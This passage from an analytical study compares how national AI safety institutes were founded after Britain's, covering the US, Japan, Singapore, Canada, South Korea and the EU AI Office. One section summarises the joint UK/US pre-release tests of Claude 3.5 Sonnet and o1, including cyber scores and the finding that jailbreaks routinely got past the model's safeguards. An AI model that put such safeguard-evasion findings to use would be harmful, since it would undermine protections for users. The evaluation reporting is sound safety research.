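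## The United States and Japan as first followers

The United States announced its institute on 1 November 2023, six days after Sunak announced the British one and a day before he launched it. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told the delegates at Bletchley Park, and Vice President Kamala Harris announced it in a speech at the American embassy in London. The order of events suggests copying, and *Kamala Harris launches US push to shape AI 'in the public interest'* (Stickings, 2023) described Washington as "imitating" Sunak's move of the previous week.

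A British official gave another account in Bloomberg News' *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023), saying that the Americans had told Britain months earlier that they planned to open an institute, and that the announcement was meant to coincide with the summit. If so, the Americans cannot have copied Sunak's October announcement, though they could still have copied the British taskforce, which had been public since the spring. The official also had a reason to play down any rivalry, because reporters were asking whether Washington had upstaged the summit. An American official told Bloomberg that the two governments had worked very closely on the summit and the policies they announced around it, so they may have developed the idea partly together.

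There was still some rivalry. Anand Menon, director of the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, told Bloomberg News that the Americans "definitely cut across the summit", and a White House official told Stickings that Harris's speech was meant to "re-assert US global leadership on AI". *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a comparison published in September 2024 by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, attributes the spread of institutes partly to each country wanting to shape international AI governance in its own way. Governments with this motive are competing for influence rather than for investment or export markets, so each needs its own institute whether or not the first one has produced results.

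The two governments also described the problem differently. In her London speech, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Harris argued that AI safety must cover "the full spectrum of AI risk". Her examples included a pensioner who loses health cover because of a faulty algorithm and a father wrongly imprisoned after biased facial recognition. She also hoped that American rules for the government's own use of AI would become a model for other countries.

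### What the executive order and NIST already provided

The domestic origin of the American institute was an executive order on AI that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, two days before the announcement. In the order (Federal Register, 2023), Biden gave much of the technical work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards but does not regulate. Earlier that year, NIST had published the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and reducing the risks of AI systems.

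NIST had 270 days to write guidelines for developing AI safely, start work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities, particularly in cybersecurity and biosecurity, and explain how developers should "red-team" their models (deliberately attack them to find flaws). It also had to help make test environments available. Biden separately told the Department of Energy to build tools for evaluating whether AI could contribute to nuclear, chemical and biological threats.

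All of this resembles what a safety institute does, but the order's testing provisions assign this work to NIST and do not mention a new institute. The institute appeared two days later as the means of carrying out the order. In her speech at Bletchley, *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023*, Raimondo (2023) welcomed the British launch and said the American institute, inside NIST, would "fulfill priorities of the Executive Order".

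The order also required companies to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including how it had performed in red-team tests. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Britain had no equivalent requirement. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, explained in CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), an interview at a Washington think tank, that most models then on the market had used up to about 10²⁵ operations, so the rule was aimed at the next generation. The institute had no power to compel anyone, and a different part of the Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security, was responsible for the reporting requirement. In July 2024 the bureau had still not finished the detailed rules.

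The American institute's lack of regulatory powers is weak evidence that it copied the British one, because an institute inside NIST would have lacked them even if Britain had never founded its own. Kelly gave another reason, that frontier models were changing too fast for anything but a nimble, research-led body. The lack of powers would otherwise suggest imitation, because the Biden administration, unlike Sunak's government, wanted legislation. Harris called the voluntary promises that AI companies had made to the White House "an initial step", warned that some firms put profit before safety when government oversight is weak, and asked Congress for laws.

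The consortium of outside organisations also came from NIST's habits. Kelly told CSIS that NIST had used such consortia for decades to inform its work. Raimondo announced the consortium and the institute together, and the next day NIST (2023) called for members and described the consortium as a "core element" of the new body. By the summer of 2024 it had 280 members, including AI developers, universities, civil society groups, and companies in health care and finance. It had task forces on biosecurity, safeguards and getting organisations to adopt NIST's risk framework. The British taskforce had partners too, but it hired them for particular pieces of work and had nothing on this scale.

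The name "AI Safety Institute" is harder to explain by NIST's past. NIST could have done everything in the order through its existing laboratories, or through a programme with almost any other name, and two governments are unlikely to have chosen the same name independently within a week. The shared name suggests copying, or at least close coordination.

The other is the decision to have government staff test companies' models before release. In the order, Biden had mainly asked NIST for guidance and facilities to help others test models. The institute's founding announcement, *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), gave evaluation of the most advanced models as a main purpose, but the specific tasks it listed were developing standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, and providing test environments for researchers.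 By May 2024 the institute planned to test advanced models itself before release, according to the strategy document that Araujo and colleagues quote. It had moved towards the British practice while working with British officials.

Even the American use of government testers had a domestic explanation. In 2023 leading American developers had promised the White House that they would have their models tested for risks. Gregory Allen, who interviewed Kelly at CSIS, recalled wondering who in the American government was qualified to test them. A team of government testers could meet that need.

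Without Britain, NIST would probably still have written guidance and built tools for testing frontier models, since Biden had ordered it to. The British example, or the joint planning around the summit, probably explains why this work became a separate institute with that name, announced on that day. It may also have led the government to start testing models directly sooner. The American institute therefore looks much more like an existing programme that took on a British form than a copy of the whole design.

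### A small budget and well-known hires

The United States copied the form of the British institute but not its level of funding. The American institute had $10 million for 2024–25 and, by the count of Araujo and colleagues in October 2024, around a dozen staff. Allen put the British budget at about £50 million a year, or $65 million, more than six times as much. The American funding was also less secure, which mattered as much as its size. Britain had promised its institute funding until the end of the decade, while Congress decided NIST's budget each year. In September 2024, two months before the presidential election, the Centre for Future Generations warned that this left the American institute exposed to short-term politics.

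In February 2024 Raimondo named Kelly director and Elham Tabassi chief technology officer (NIST, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*). Both appointments tied the institute to its domestic roots. Kelly came from the White House, where she had been one of the main people behind the executive order, and had earlier helped build a start-up. Tabassi had led NIST's work on the risk framework.

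The best-known technical appointment followed in April, when Paul Christiano became head of AI safety. He had helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. He had also sat on the advisory board of the British taskforce. His move is a good example of what DiMaggio and Powell call normative pressure, since he advised one government on its testing body and then helped run another's.

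The Centre for Future Generations treats the speed of such hiring as a sign of health and notes that Christiano arrived 74 days into the institute's setup, counting from the appointment of its leadership. Counting from the announcement at Bletchley, it took about five and a half months. The British taskforce had already been hiring for months before it became an institute, so the Americans started with much less in place.

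Kelly described her organisation as a "nimble startup" inside government, nearly the same phrase the British taskforce had used about itself. But the institute's first results were typical of a standards agency. On 26 July 2024, the order's 270-day deadline, it released draft guidance on preventing the deliberate misuse of advanced models, with seven objectives and 21 recommended practices, and gave the public 45 days to comment. The draft came out alongside final versions of guidance on secure software, a version of the risk framework for generative AI, and a plan for international work on standards. Kelly hoped that customers would use the misuse guidance to question developers. A bank buying an AI system, for example, could ask whether its supplier followed the recommended practices. Demands from large buyers could thus give the guidance some effect without legal force.

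### Agreements with Britain and with two developers

On 1 April 2024 Raimondo and the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, signed an agreement between the two institutes. According to the UK government's published summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluating models, including methods and computing infrastructure, and to run at least one joint test on a model that was already public. They also planned to collaborate on research, consider exchanging staff, and share information as far as national laws and their contracts allowed.

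A developer that gives one institute access to an unreleased model can restrict by contract what that institute tells anyone else, so British officials could not necessarily pass on what they learned. At the signing, Raimondo said that the two institutes would keep their tests and guidelines as closely aligned as possible, and that she expected further partnerships to grow into a global network (*Remarks by U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo*).

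From this point, similarities between the two bodies are poor evidence of imitation, since both governments had agreed to make their methods more alike. Holzinger and Knill would call this harmonisation. The agreement also made learning much easier. Kelly told CSIS in July that her institute had been able to use British work on sets of evaluations, much of it openly available through the Inspect software, instead of duplicating it. The Americans were now taking a particular part of the British design because it was useful to them, but this was months after they had founded their institute.

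In July, Kelly said that all the leading developers had committed to working with the institute on tests, and that she expected testing to begin within months. On 29 August the institute announced written agreements with two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI. Each agreement set out a framework for access to the company's major new models before and after release, and for joint research on measuring and reducing risks, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart in suggesting safety improvements to the companies.

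These agreements were more definite than the promise Sunak had announced in June 2023. They named the companies whose "major new models" they covered and specified both stages of testing. Access still depended on consent, and the announcement mentioned neither a minimum testing period nor a right to delay a release. Google and Meta, which had attended the Bletchley session on testing, were not part of the agreements.

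NIST presented the agreements as building on Biden's order and on the companies' promises to the White House. American officials may also have wanted written terms because Britain had struggled to turn a verbal promise into access. They did not give that reason in the announcement, and lawyers in any large government agency would probably have asked for written terms anyway.

Britain's record apparently influenced the AI companies. Some developers told the Centre for Future Generations that they chose to work with the British institute because it did the best work, not because it was first. This evidence is anecdotal, and companies have reasons to flatter a government tester. But developers could see the quality of British testing firsthand when other governments mostly could not.

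### The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The first published results were for an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the company released on 22 October 2024. Britain had tested the original version, but this time the British and American institutes both tested the model and gave Anthropic their findings before the launch. They published a summary and a long technical report on 19 November. They then tested OpenAI's o1, which was released on 5 December. These reports gave the public the results of pre-release government tests on named models, which Britain had not published by May. They appeared a year after the American institute's founding and nine months after Japan's.

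The technical report on Claude (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) covered biology, cyber attack, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. For o1, the two institutes covered the first three of these areas.

Each institute ran its own tests. Staff first tried preliminary versions on separate practice tasks and checked the results for signs that a badly written prompt or a faulty tool was holding the model back. They fixed these problems before running the full tests. For many tasks they set the model up as an "agent". Their software gave the model a description of the task and a set of tools, then carried out each action the model proposed and reported the result back until the model succeeded or ran out of steps.

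Most of the cyber tasks were "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a practice system and find hidden text. The testers gave each model ten attempts and counted a task as solved if any of them succeeded. This raises scores considerably, since a model with a one in ten chance of solving a task on each independent attempt has about a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten. The method makes sense when an attacker can easily check whether an attack worked and can keep trying.

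| Cyber tasks (best of ten attempts) | Tester | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public competition challenges | US | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| "Technical non-expert" level | UK | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| "Cybersecurity apprentice" level | UK | 36% | 29% | 46% | 46% |

Many of the differences are fragile because the tests had few tasks. The Claude test had 14 tasks at apprentice level, which on the British scale corresponds to one to three years of professional experience in cybersecurity, so the gap between 36% and 29% was a single task. Claude also solved just one fewer of the 40 American challenges than the best comparison model. The standard error, which measures how much a score might change with a different selection of similar tasks, is about 13 percentage points for the apprentice result and 7 for the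 American one. The 10-point lead of o1 on the American challenges amounted to four tasks. None of the models in the Claude test solved any of the three British tasks that experts rated at practitioner level or above.

In biology, the American institute tested Claude on five of the eight question sets in LAB-Bench, a public collection of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. Without software tools, the model did much worse than human experts on everything except reading tables. With programming tools for handling biological data, it did slightly better than the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. Testing the model only without tools would have understated what a user could do with it. Britain also tested biology but did not publish its findings.

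Claude had a modest lead in the tests of software and AI development. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the Americans asked it to improve machine-learning models and scored the results from 0% (no improvement) to 100% (the most that humans had achieved). Claude averaged 57%, against 48% for the best comparison model. On British tests, it succeeded at 66% of software engineering tasks, against 64%, and at 47% of general reasoning tasks, against 35%.

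The results on safeguards were the most worrying. In most cases, the publicly available jailbreaks the Americans used got past the built-in safeguards they tested. The British team added jailbreaks of its own and also routinely got past the safeguards. Earlier research had found the same weakness in other companies' systems, and developers can have further defences outside the model. NIST did not report that Anthropic had changed the model or its launch in response.

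The testers warned readers not to treat their findings as a judgement on whether either model was safe or ready for release. The account of the method in their technical reports describes the time allowed only as a "limited period". They expected that users with more time would find better ways to get results from the models and to get past Claude's safeguards. They had also spent far less on running the models than it would have cost to pay a person for the same work, so a well-funded user might get more out of them.

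Another problem was that the institutes tested an early version of o1. In their December report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) noted that it made errors when using tools and formatting its answers, and lacked some of the safety measures planned for the public version. They adapted their software to help it recover from its errors, but a version better suited to tools might have scored higher. These errors may be why o1 did worse than an older model on the easier British tasks. The Ada Lovelace Institute had raised this difficulty in May 2024, noting that testers may not receive the same system as the public.

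The two institutes tested models in somewhat different ways. The Americans relied heavily on public benchmarks, which outsiders can check but which developers may have included in their training data. Of Britain's 47 cyber tasks, 32 were private, which reduced that risk but made the results harder to verify. The Americans had adapted their cyber benchmark to run with the British Inspect software, and for o1 they brought in specialists from the National Security Agency and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to review what the models had done. By the end of 2024 the American institute was therefore doing the kind of work it was set up to do, with a small staff and some British tools, so it was not a case of decoupling, in which an organization adopts a form without the practices that go with it.

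The US institute's position was still insecure. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role*, from early 2025, describes it as established only "on a temporary basis" within NIST. On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order, and the institute lost the mandate that had justified it. The new administration renamed the institute five months later.

### Japan's institute

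Japan founded its institute in February 2024, three months after Bletchley. It gave the institute the same English name as the British one but placed it in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. Several ministries steer the institute jointly, and some of its staff are on loan from other organisations. Like NIST, the agency gave the new institute an existing administration to work within. Joint steering, which the British institute did not have, helps officials coordinate guidance across government, but it does not by itself create a team able to test frontier models.

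Japan also had a domestic reason to act. As president of the G7 group of rich democracies in 2023, it had launched the Hiroshima Process, an effort to agree on principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. A technical body to help put those principles into practice was a sensible next step. Araujo and colleagues mention this background but still count Japan among the countries that the British process heavily influenced. Japan had little chance to learn from British results, since Britain had not yet published any findings from pre-deployment tests.

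The institute says that it supports the government by surveying AI safety, examining evaluation methods and creating standards, and it announced that it would not carry out research and development. But the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, lists research and development as the institute's role. The difference is mostly one of wording, because the activities the think tank lists are working out how to design and carry out evaluations, studying possible standards and coordinating with other countries, none of which requires a laboratory like Britain's.

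Its early work followed from this description. The institute concentrated on guides that help companies and others evaluate and red-team AI systems, and it worked to align Japanese guidance with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. This alignment lets Japanese companies that do business in the United States follow one set of practices and show that it meets both countries' expectations. Japan took its institute's name and general form from the British model launched at Bletchley, but drew much of the content from the United States.

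In the autumn of 2024 there was no public sign that the Japanese institute had tested an unreleased frontier model. Araujo and colleagues described Japan as "downstream", meaning that it would use other institutes' research and evaluations while Britain and the United States developed the tests. They found that only Britain had published significant work on actual evaluations by then. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) credited Britain, followed by the United States and Singapore, with securing access to models through partnerships with leading developers. Neither account suggests that pre-deployment testing had become part of the Japanese institute's work, but Japan's absence from the 2025 list is only weak evidence, since the institute could have tested a model in confidence or with another institute's help.

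This difference from Britain looks more like adaptation than decoupling, because Japan's institute promised something narrower from the start and did much of it. Most frontier developers were American, and British and American teams were already testing their models, so writing guides and using other countries' results was a reasonable way to spend limited resources. It may also have been all that an institute with borrowed staff could manage. Its funding was too unclear for either Araujo and colleagues or the Centre for Future Generations to give a figure.

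Neither comparison extends beyond 2024, so neither can show whether Japan's later expansion plans used the British institute as a benchmark. An official staffing target based on the size of the British institute's staff would be direct evidence of British influence in 2025 or 2026, but it would not be enough to show learning.

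## Singapore, Canada, South Korea and the European Union

Between May and November 2024, Singapore, Canada and South Korea each gained an AI safety institute, and the European Union gave its new AI regulator the same role. At the Seoul summit in May, governments had agreed to link their institutes in an international network, and a government with such a body could help decide what the network did. This incentive, which Japan had lacked in February, applied whether or not the British institute had made anyone safer.

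| | How it joined | Host | Power to compel developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Designated an existing research centre, May 2024 | A university, with a government agency in overall charge | None |
| Canada | Launched a new institute, November 2024 | The federal innovation ministry | None |
| South Korea | Opened a new institute, November 2024 | ETRI, a public research institute | None of its own |
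| European Union | Added the role to a new regulator, 2024 | The European Commission | Yes, under the AI Act |

### Singapore's existing research centre

Singapore already had much of what it needed. In June 2022, seventeen months before Bletchley, it announced the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University. The National Research Foundation and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the agency that regulates and promotes the country's digital industries, funded the centre with S$50 million. IMDA's *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment* describes research on ways to analyse data without exposing it, and on tools that check and explain how AI systems perform. The centre also aimed to train 100 research specialists and let businesses try out data-sharing technology, but none of this was specifically about frontier models.

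IMDA designated the Digital Trust Centre as Singapore's AI Safety Institute on 22 May 2024, according to Nanyang Technological University's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024). This was the second day of the Seoul summit and two days after the British institute published its first technical results. The timing is much more consistent with preparing to join a network than with reacting to evidence.

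The designation gave the centre a new subject (the gaps in the international science of AI safety) and new partners (the other institutes). The Digital Trust Centre's *About us* lists four initial areas: testing and evaluation, the safe design and deployment of models, "content assurance" (showing where and how AI has generated content), and governance. The centre also undertook to provide scientific advice for the country's AI policy. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us*, IMDA sets policy and deals with other governments, while the centre leads the technical work with IMDA's help. The host and the source of funding did not change. The institute still lists the 2022 grant as the source of the centre's funding, and in September 2024 the Centre for Future Generations could not establish how much of it was left.

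Singapore's testing work is also older than its institute. When IMDA announced the centre in 2022, it was already promoting AI Verify, a framework and software toolkit that it called the first of its kind in the world. The Centre for Future Generations traces the country's approach back further, to a model from 2019. AI Verify helps companies show that their own AI systems behave responsibly. A bank might use it to check the software that assesses its loan applicants. The institute instead studies how advanced models fail and whether the methods for testing them can be trusted. But it could draw on the earlier programme's people and habits, and it uses its own open-source testing tool, Moonshot, the counterpart to Britain's Inspect.

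The Singapore AI Safety Institute specialises in testing in several languages. It translated local safety benchmarks with the Japanese institute, and worked with the Canadian one to study whether AI "judges", models that grade other models' answers, are consistent across languages. Testers often use these judges because people cannot read all the answers. If a judge is more lenient in Malay than in English, a model will look safer in Malay than it is. The institute also tests AI agents, and studies emotional dependence on AI and people's habit of leaving their thinking to it.

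Singapore has four official languages, so this work is clearly useful there, and larger institutes were less likely to start with it. Singapore's institute therefore suits local conditions well. It is less clear how much of that fit came from careful adaptation, because an agency that turns an existing centre into an institute will get something suited to local conditions whether or not anyone has thought about which parts of the British design to keep.

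The label and the international role most clearly came from Britain. In October 2024 Araujo and colleagues wrote that Singapore had refocused an existing body along the lines of the British, American and Japanese institutes, but they could not tell whether it resembled them in practice. A UK government press release from the Seoul summit listed Singapore among the countries that had launched institutes since Britain's, although Britain had an interest in presenting itself as the original. The Singaporean institute's self-description mentions the network but not Britain.

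Singapore and the United Kingdom signed a memorandum on AI safety in London on 6 November 2024. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *New Singapore-UK Agreement to Strengthen Global AI Safety and Governance* (2024) describes it as in line with the commitments both governments had made at the British summit at Bletchley. The memorandum covers joint research, international standards, exchanges of information between the two countries' institutes, and the joint development of frameworks for testing AI systems throughout their life. It also provides for rules on sharing information and on intellectual property, which any joint work on a company's model would need. The memorandum built on a June 2023 agreement on emerging technologies, including AI. The two governments were therefore discussing AI before either had an institute, and Singapore could have learned a good deal in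 private about the British taskforce's progress.

Two weeks later Singapore signed a similar arrangement with the EU's AI Office, according to the European Commission's *EU and Singapore strengthen cooperation on AI safety* (2024). Other governments could easily tell whom to sign with when a country had a body called an AI safety institute.

#### Access to models in 2026

Singapore has found it much harder to get early access to models than to join the network. The Centre for Future Generations reported in September 2024 that Singapore had already red-teamed a frontier model, which put it ahead of the EU, though not necessarily before the model's release.

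The question became urgent in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. The company gave only selected firms access to the model. On 12 June IMDA signed a memorandum with Microsoft to explore ways of getting access to frontier models for testing (Lee, 2026, *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*). Microsoft had signed similar agreements with the British and American institutes. This was an indirect route for Singapore because Microsoft was not a leading developer of frontier models, but IMDA pointed out that the company had its own models and also offered those of OpenAI and Anthropic through its cloud service. However, cloud services normally sell models that are already on the market, so access through them would not normally allow testing before deployment.

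A month later a member of parliament asked how Singapore would secure its access to frontier models after a US order barred foreigners from Anthropic's Fable and Mythos. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information replied in *MDDI's Response to PQ on Continued Frontier AI Access for Singapore* (2026) that this access was helpful for specific purposes such as advanced research. The order showed that a developer's own government can block a foreign institute's access even when the developer consents, a weakness in voluntary access that British experience in 2023 and 2024 had not revealed.

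On 14 October Anthropic signed a memorandum with Singapore's digital ministry and promised technical exchanges on evaluating its models. The company's head of policy for the region said the same day that Singapore does not get priority access to unreleased models, according to Koh (2026), in *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*. Sunak had announced "early or priority access" for Britain in June 2023, before Britain had an institute. Singapore had a working institute, years of testing experience and a sovereign wealth fund among Anthropic's main investors, so copying the British model is evidently not enough to secure the same access.

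Also on 14 October, IMDA announced a guide to testing AI agents and an accreditation scheme for firms that test AI, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). Both continue the approach of AI Verify, in which the state helps companies check AI systems and show that they have done so. The British institute, by contrast, declined to certify anything when it started.

### Canada's two research streams

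Canada decided to have an institute seven months before it had one. In April 2024 the government set aside C$50 million over five years for it, as part of a C$2.4 billion package for AI. Britain had published no findings from its pre-release tests by then, so Canada committed the money without public evidence that the British institute worked. The details came later. When the minister, François-Philippe Champagne, launched the institute in Montréal on 12 November, the British results from May were public, and so were reports that companies had held back models from British testers. (The Canadian institute also goes by the initials CAISI, which the American one has shared since its renaming in 2025.)

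Canada's institute is a small office inside Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the innovation ministry. It coordinates policy, oversees the research agenda and deals with other countries' institutes. Other organisations run the research, which the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) divides into two streams.

Researchers propose the projects in one of the Canadian institute's two streams. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation with an international membership, awards the grants to experts in Canada and abroad. CIFAR put the federal contribution at C$27 million, more than half of the institute's initial budget. In the other stream, the government chooses the projects and the National Research Council, the main federal research agency, carries them out. These projects address government priorities such as cybersecurity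 or involve joint work with other institutes.

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a ministerial briefing, describes the work in each stream. CIFAR had announced ten one-off grants for risky but promising ideas, on subjects such as misinformation and making AI models follow human values. It had also set up two longer collaborations, one on AI-generated material reaching the courts and the other on AI models that treat speakers of minority dialects unfairly. The National Research Council had started 13 projects, including work on deepfake detection, robot safety, the risks of autonomous agents, and new benchmarks.

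These projects cover a wider range of subjects than the British institute's early evaluations did, and much of the work has little to do with frontier models. Tech Policy Press' *Initial Takeaways from the Canadian AI Safety Institute Launch* asked whether Canada would give priority to the most serious risks from the next generation of systems. The list of projects only partly answers that question. The Canadian AI Safety Institute names fraud and impersonation among the risks it was founded to address, alongside dangerous systems and those that hinder human oversight, so research on deepfakes is part of its mandate.

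Canada already had most of the structure in place. CIFAR had run the national AI strategy for the government since 2017, and the strategy's three research institutes, in Edmonton, Montréal and Toronto, provided a large supply of academic specialists. Britain had to hire a research team for its ministry, while Canada could pay researchers who stayed where they were. Canada's approach is cheaper and quicker, but it gives the government less control over what the researchers study and fewer staff of its own who can test a model at short notice when a developer offers one.

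#### Did Canada learn from British difficulties?

Some months before Canada launched its AI safety institute, the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute published *What might the Canadian AI Safety Institute look like?*, which examined the British, American and European bodies for lessons. It noted that critics blamed the British reliance on voluntary access for "very limited buy-in" from companies. It suggested that Canada offer companies incentives to take part, adapt British grant programmes, and consider legal powers to compel access or block a release. It also suggested that Canada might combine research with regulation, as the EU had, because the government's AI bill resembled the European approach. The Logic, a Canadian business publication, also reported the British institute's trouble with access when it covered the new Canadian institute.

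The government did not give its institute such powers. The bill died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025, and the national AI strategy of June 2026 set no timetable for legislation, according to the Cultural Policy Hub's *Canada's National AI Strategy*.

The Canadian institute's research grants and work on deepfakes need no early access to anyone's models, so it can be productive even if every American developer refuses to give it access. The official documents do not give this as a reason for the design, and Canada would probably have turned to CIFAR and the National Research Council in any case.

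The Canadian documents name Bletchley repeatedly. The launch announcement presented the institute's international work as building on the Bletchley Declaration. Brooks (2024), in *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute*, an article for CIFAR, also linked the C$50 million to the declaration. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2024), a briefing from the month of the launch, gave the minister an explanation of the institute that listed the dangers in the declaration, including disinformation, cyberattacks and biological weapons. None of these texts cites a British test result or explains why an institute would reduce the dangers better than some other body. Canada took its account of the problem from a summit Britain organised, and apparently treated an institute as the natural response. This is closer to emulation than to learning,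 although a short ministerial briefing would be unlikely to include a careful comparison of institutions.

#### The partnership with Britain

Britain was involved before the Canadian institute existed. The UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership*, published on 20 May 2024, set up a framework for secondments and a joint research programme on "systemic AI safety". Under it, the two countries also agreed to share expertise to support testing, and the British institute offered the future Canadian one part of its priority access to the UK's public computing resource for joint research. Canadian officials were therefore in formal contact with the British institute while designing their own, which gave them a better opportunity to learn from it than the Americans or Japanese had in 2023.

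The Canadian institute signed a memorandum with Cohere, a Canadian developer of large language models, and in July 2025 it entered a C$1 million partnership with the British institute to fund research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes the April 2024 agreement between the American and British institutes as a model that Singapore adopted that November and Canada in June 2025. But Canada's partnership with Britain preceded Singapore's, coming only seven weeks after the American one. Britain was probably offering similar terms to several countries at about the same time, which would explain why the agreements are alike even if nobody copied the American text.

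Britain and Canada renewed their partnership on 13 October 2026, during a visit to London by Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. In the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they promised to work together on standards that both countries could recognise and to hold regular exchanges on what frontier models can do and how to evaluate them. They also promised to share more information, using the channels of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance for sensitive reports. The use of these channels is new since 2024 and may matter most, because it gives Canada a way to receive findings that Britain would not publish. It does not override contracts in which developers limit what British testers may pass on.

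The wording on staff has become less ambitious. In 2024 the governments undertook to put measures in place for secondments, but in 2026 they were still "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. Some exchanges may have taken place in the meantime, but after two and a half years they were evidently not routine. The 2026 statement, also published as Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026), describes the partnership as combining Canadian strength in AI research with British expertise in testing and evaluation. Two years after its launch, the Canadian institute was still not presenting itself as Britain's equal in testing and evaluation, the activity that defines the British model.

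Canada may be trying to catch up. The June 2026 strategy included C$50 million for the institute, according to McLauchlan (2026) in *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*, and the government expected the money to produce "transparent evaluations of AI models", among other things. The 2025 ministerial briefing mentions joint exercises with other institutes but no Canadian test of an unreleased model. As with Japan, this is not a clear case of decoupling, because Canada had promised mainly research and has funded much of it.

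### South Korea's institute and the AI Basic Act

South Korea co-hosted the Seoul summit and opened its institute six months later inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large public laboratory. In September 2024 the Centre for Future Generations had left Korea out of its comparison because the government had not yet announced detailed plans. Keeping up with its peers is a plausible motive, since Korea had just hosted the agreement to form a network of institutes and would have been embarrassed to have none of its own. Korea also has its own AI developers and was preparing a general AI law at the time, which are other plausible reasons for opening an institute.

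The National Assembly passed that law, the AI Basic Act, in December 2024, a month after the institute opened. The act took effect in January 2026. Article 12 allows the science minister to run an AI safety institute and lists its tasks, which include analysing risks, studying how to evaluate safety, and working with other countries. The British institute began without such a legal basis. A Korean government could not repeal Article 12 by itself, but the article only permits an institute, so it offers limited protection against closure.

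The Act also departs from the British approach by requiring developers whose systems exceed a set amount of training computation to assess and reduce the risks and report the results to the science ministry. The ministry, not the institute, enforces these duties, so Korea has in effect kept the British separation between testers and regulators while adding the regulator that Britain lacked. The institute's tasks are similar enough to the British ones to suggest borrowing, but Korea differed from Britain by housing its institute in a state laboratory and including it in a broader AI law.

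Its practical testing includes joint work with Singapore's institute on whether AI agents leak data while doing routine tasks. An agent that handles someone's email, for example, might pass on private information without any attacker asking for it. Such tests are immediately useful to companies that use agents, and they don't require unreleased models, so they suit institutes with less access than the British one.

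### The European Union's regulator

The EU's AI Office is the hardest to call a copy of the British institute, because it would have existed without the Bletchley summit. Araujo and colleagues trace its design to 2021, when the EU began planning a body to govern AI, two years before Sunak's taskforce. The office opened in 2024 as part of the European Commission, to help apply the EU's AI Act across the European market.

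Even so, the Act shares some wording with the Bletchley Declaration. One of its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the law, lists dangers of general-purpose models that "international approaches" have identified, including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The same phrase appears in the declaration, which Araujo and colleagues quote at length. Two groups of drafters would not have written it independently. But the EU had signed the declaration, so it was reusing a text it had agreed to, and the part it reused describes risks rather than a design for an institution.

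According to the Centre for Future Generations, the Commission gave the EU AI Office the duties of a safety institute when governments announced the network of institutes, after the office's main purpose had been settled. The office does have some features of a safety institute. It has an AI safety unit, plans to evaluate general-purpose models, holds technical talks with other institutes and represents the EU in the network.

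#### The argument that it is not a true institute

The Centre for Future Generations argued in September 2024 that these parts did not amount to an institute. The office had a much wider remit than any of the others and had to balance safety against innovation and the spread of AI. It had grown out of existing Commission structures, which the think tank expected to make it slower. It also had to enforce the law against the companies whose trust it would need as a tester.

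As evidence, the think tank compared how quickly each body hired. The British taskforce had its first prominent researchers within 81 days, and the American institute had Christiano after 74. More than 104 days after its launch, the AI Office had neither a head for its safety unit nor a chief scientist. The think tank put the AI Office a further 40 days behind the Americans and 80 behind the British when it counted from the first announcement of each body and its funding rather than from the appointment of its leaders.

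These figures are good evidence that the office started slowly, but they show little else. The British team's early recruits included an adviser and a research director who kept his university post, and such people are quicker to appoint than the permanent manager of a Commission unit. The comparison also covers only the office's first few months, when a single appointment could have changed the result. A more serious concern is that the office lacked leaders for the work the Commission had added to its original job, since a regulator with a legal deadline tends to prioritise the posts needed to meet it.

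The think tank proposed that the office concentrate on enforcement and leave the scientific work to a new body, perhaps a European AI laboratory modelled on CERN, the physics research centre near Geneva. That would have brought Europe closer to the British model, which separates testing from regulation.

#### The reply that legal powers solve the access problem

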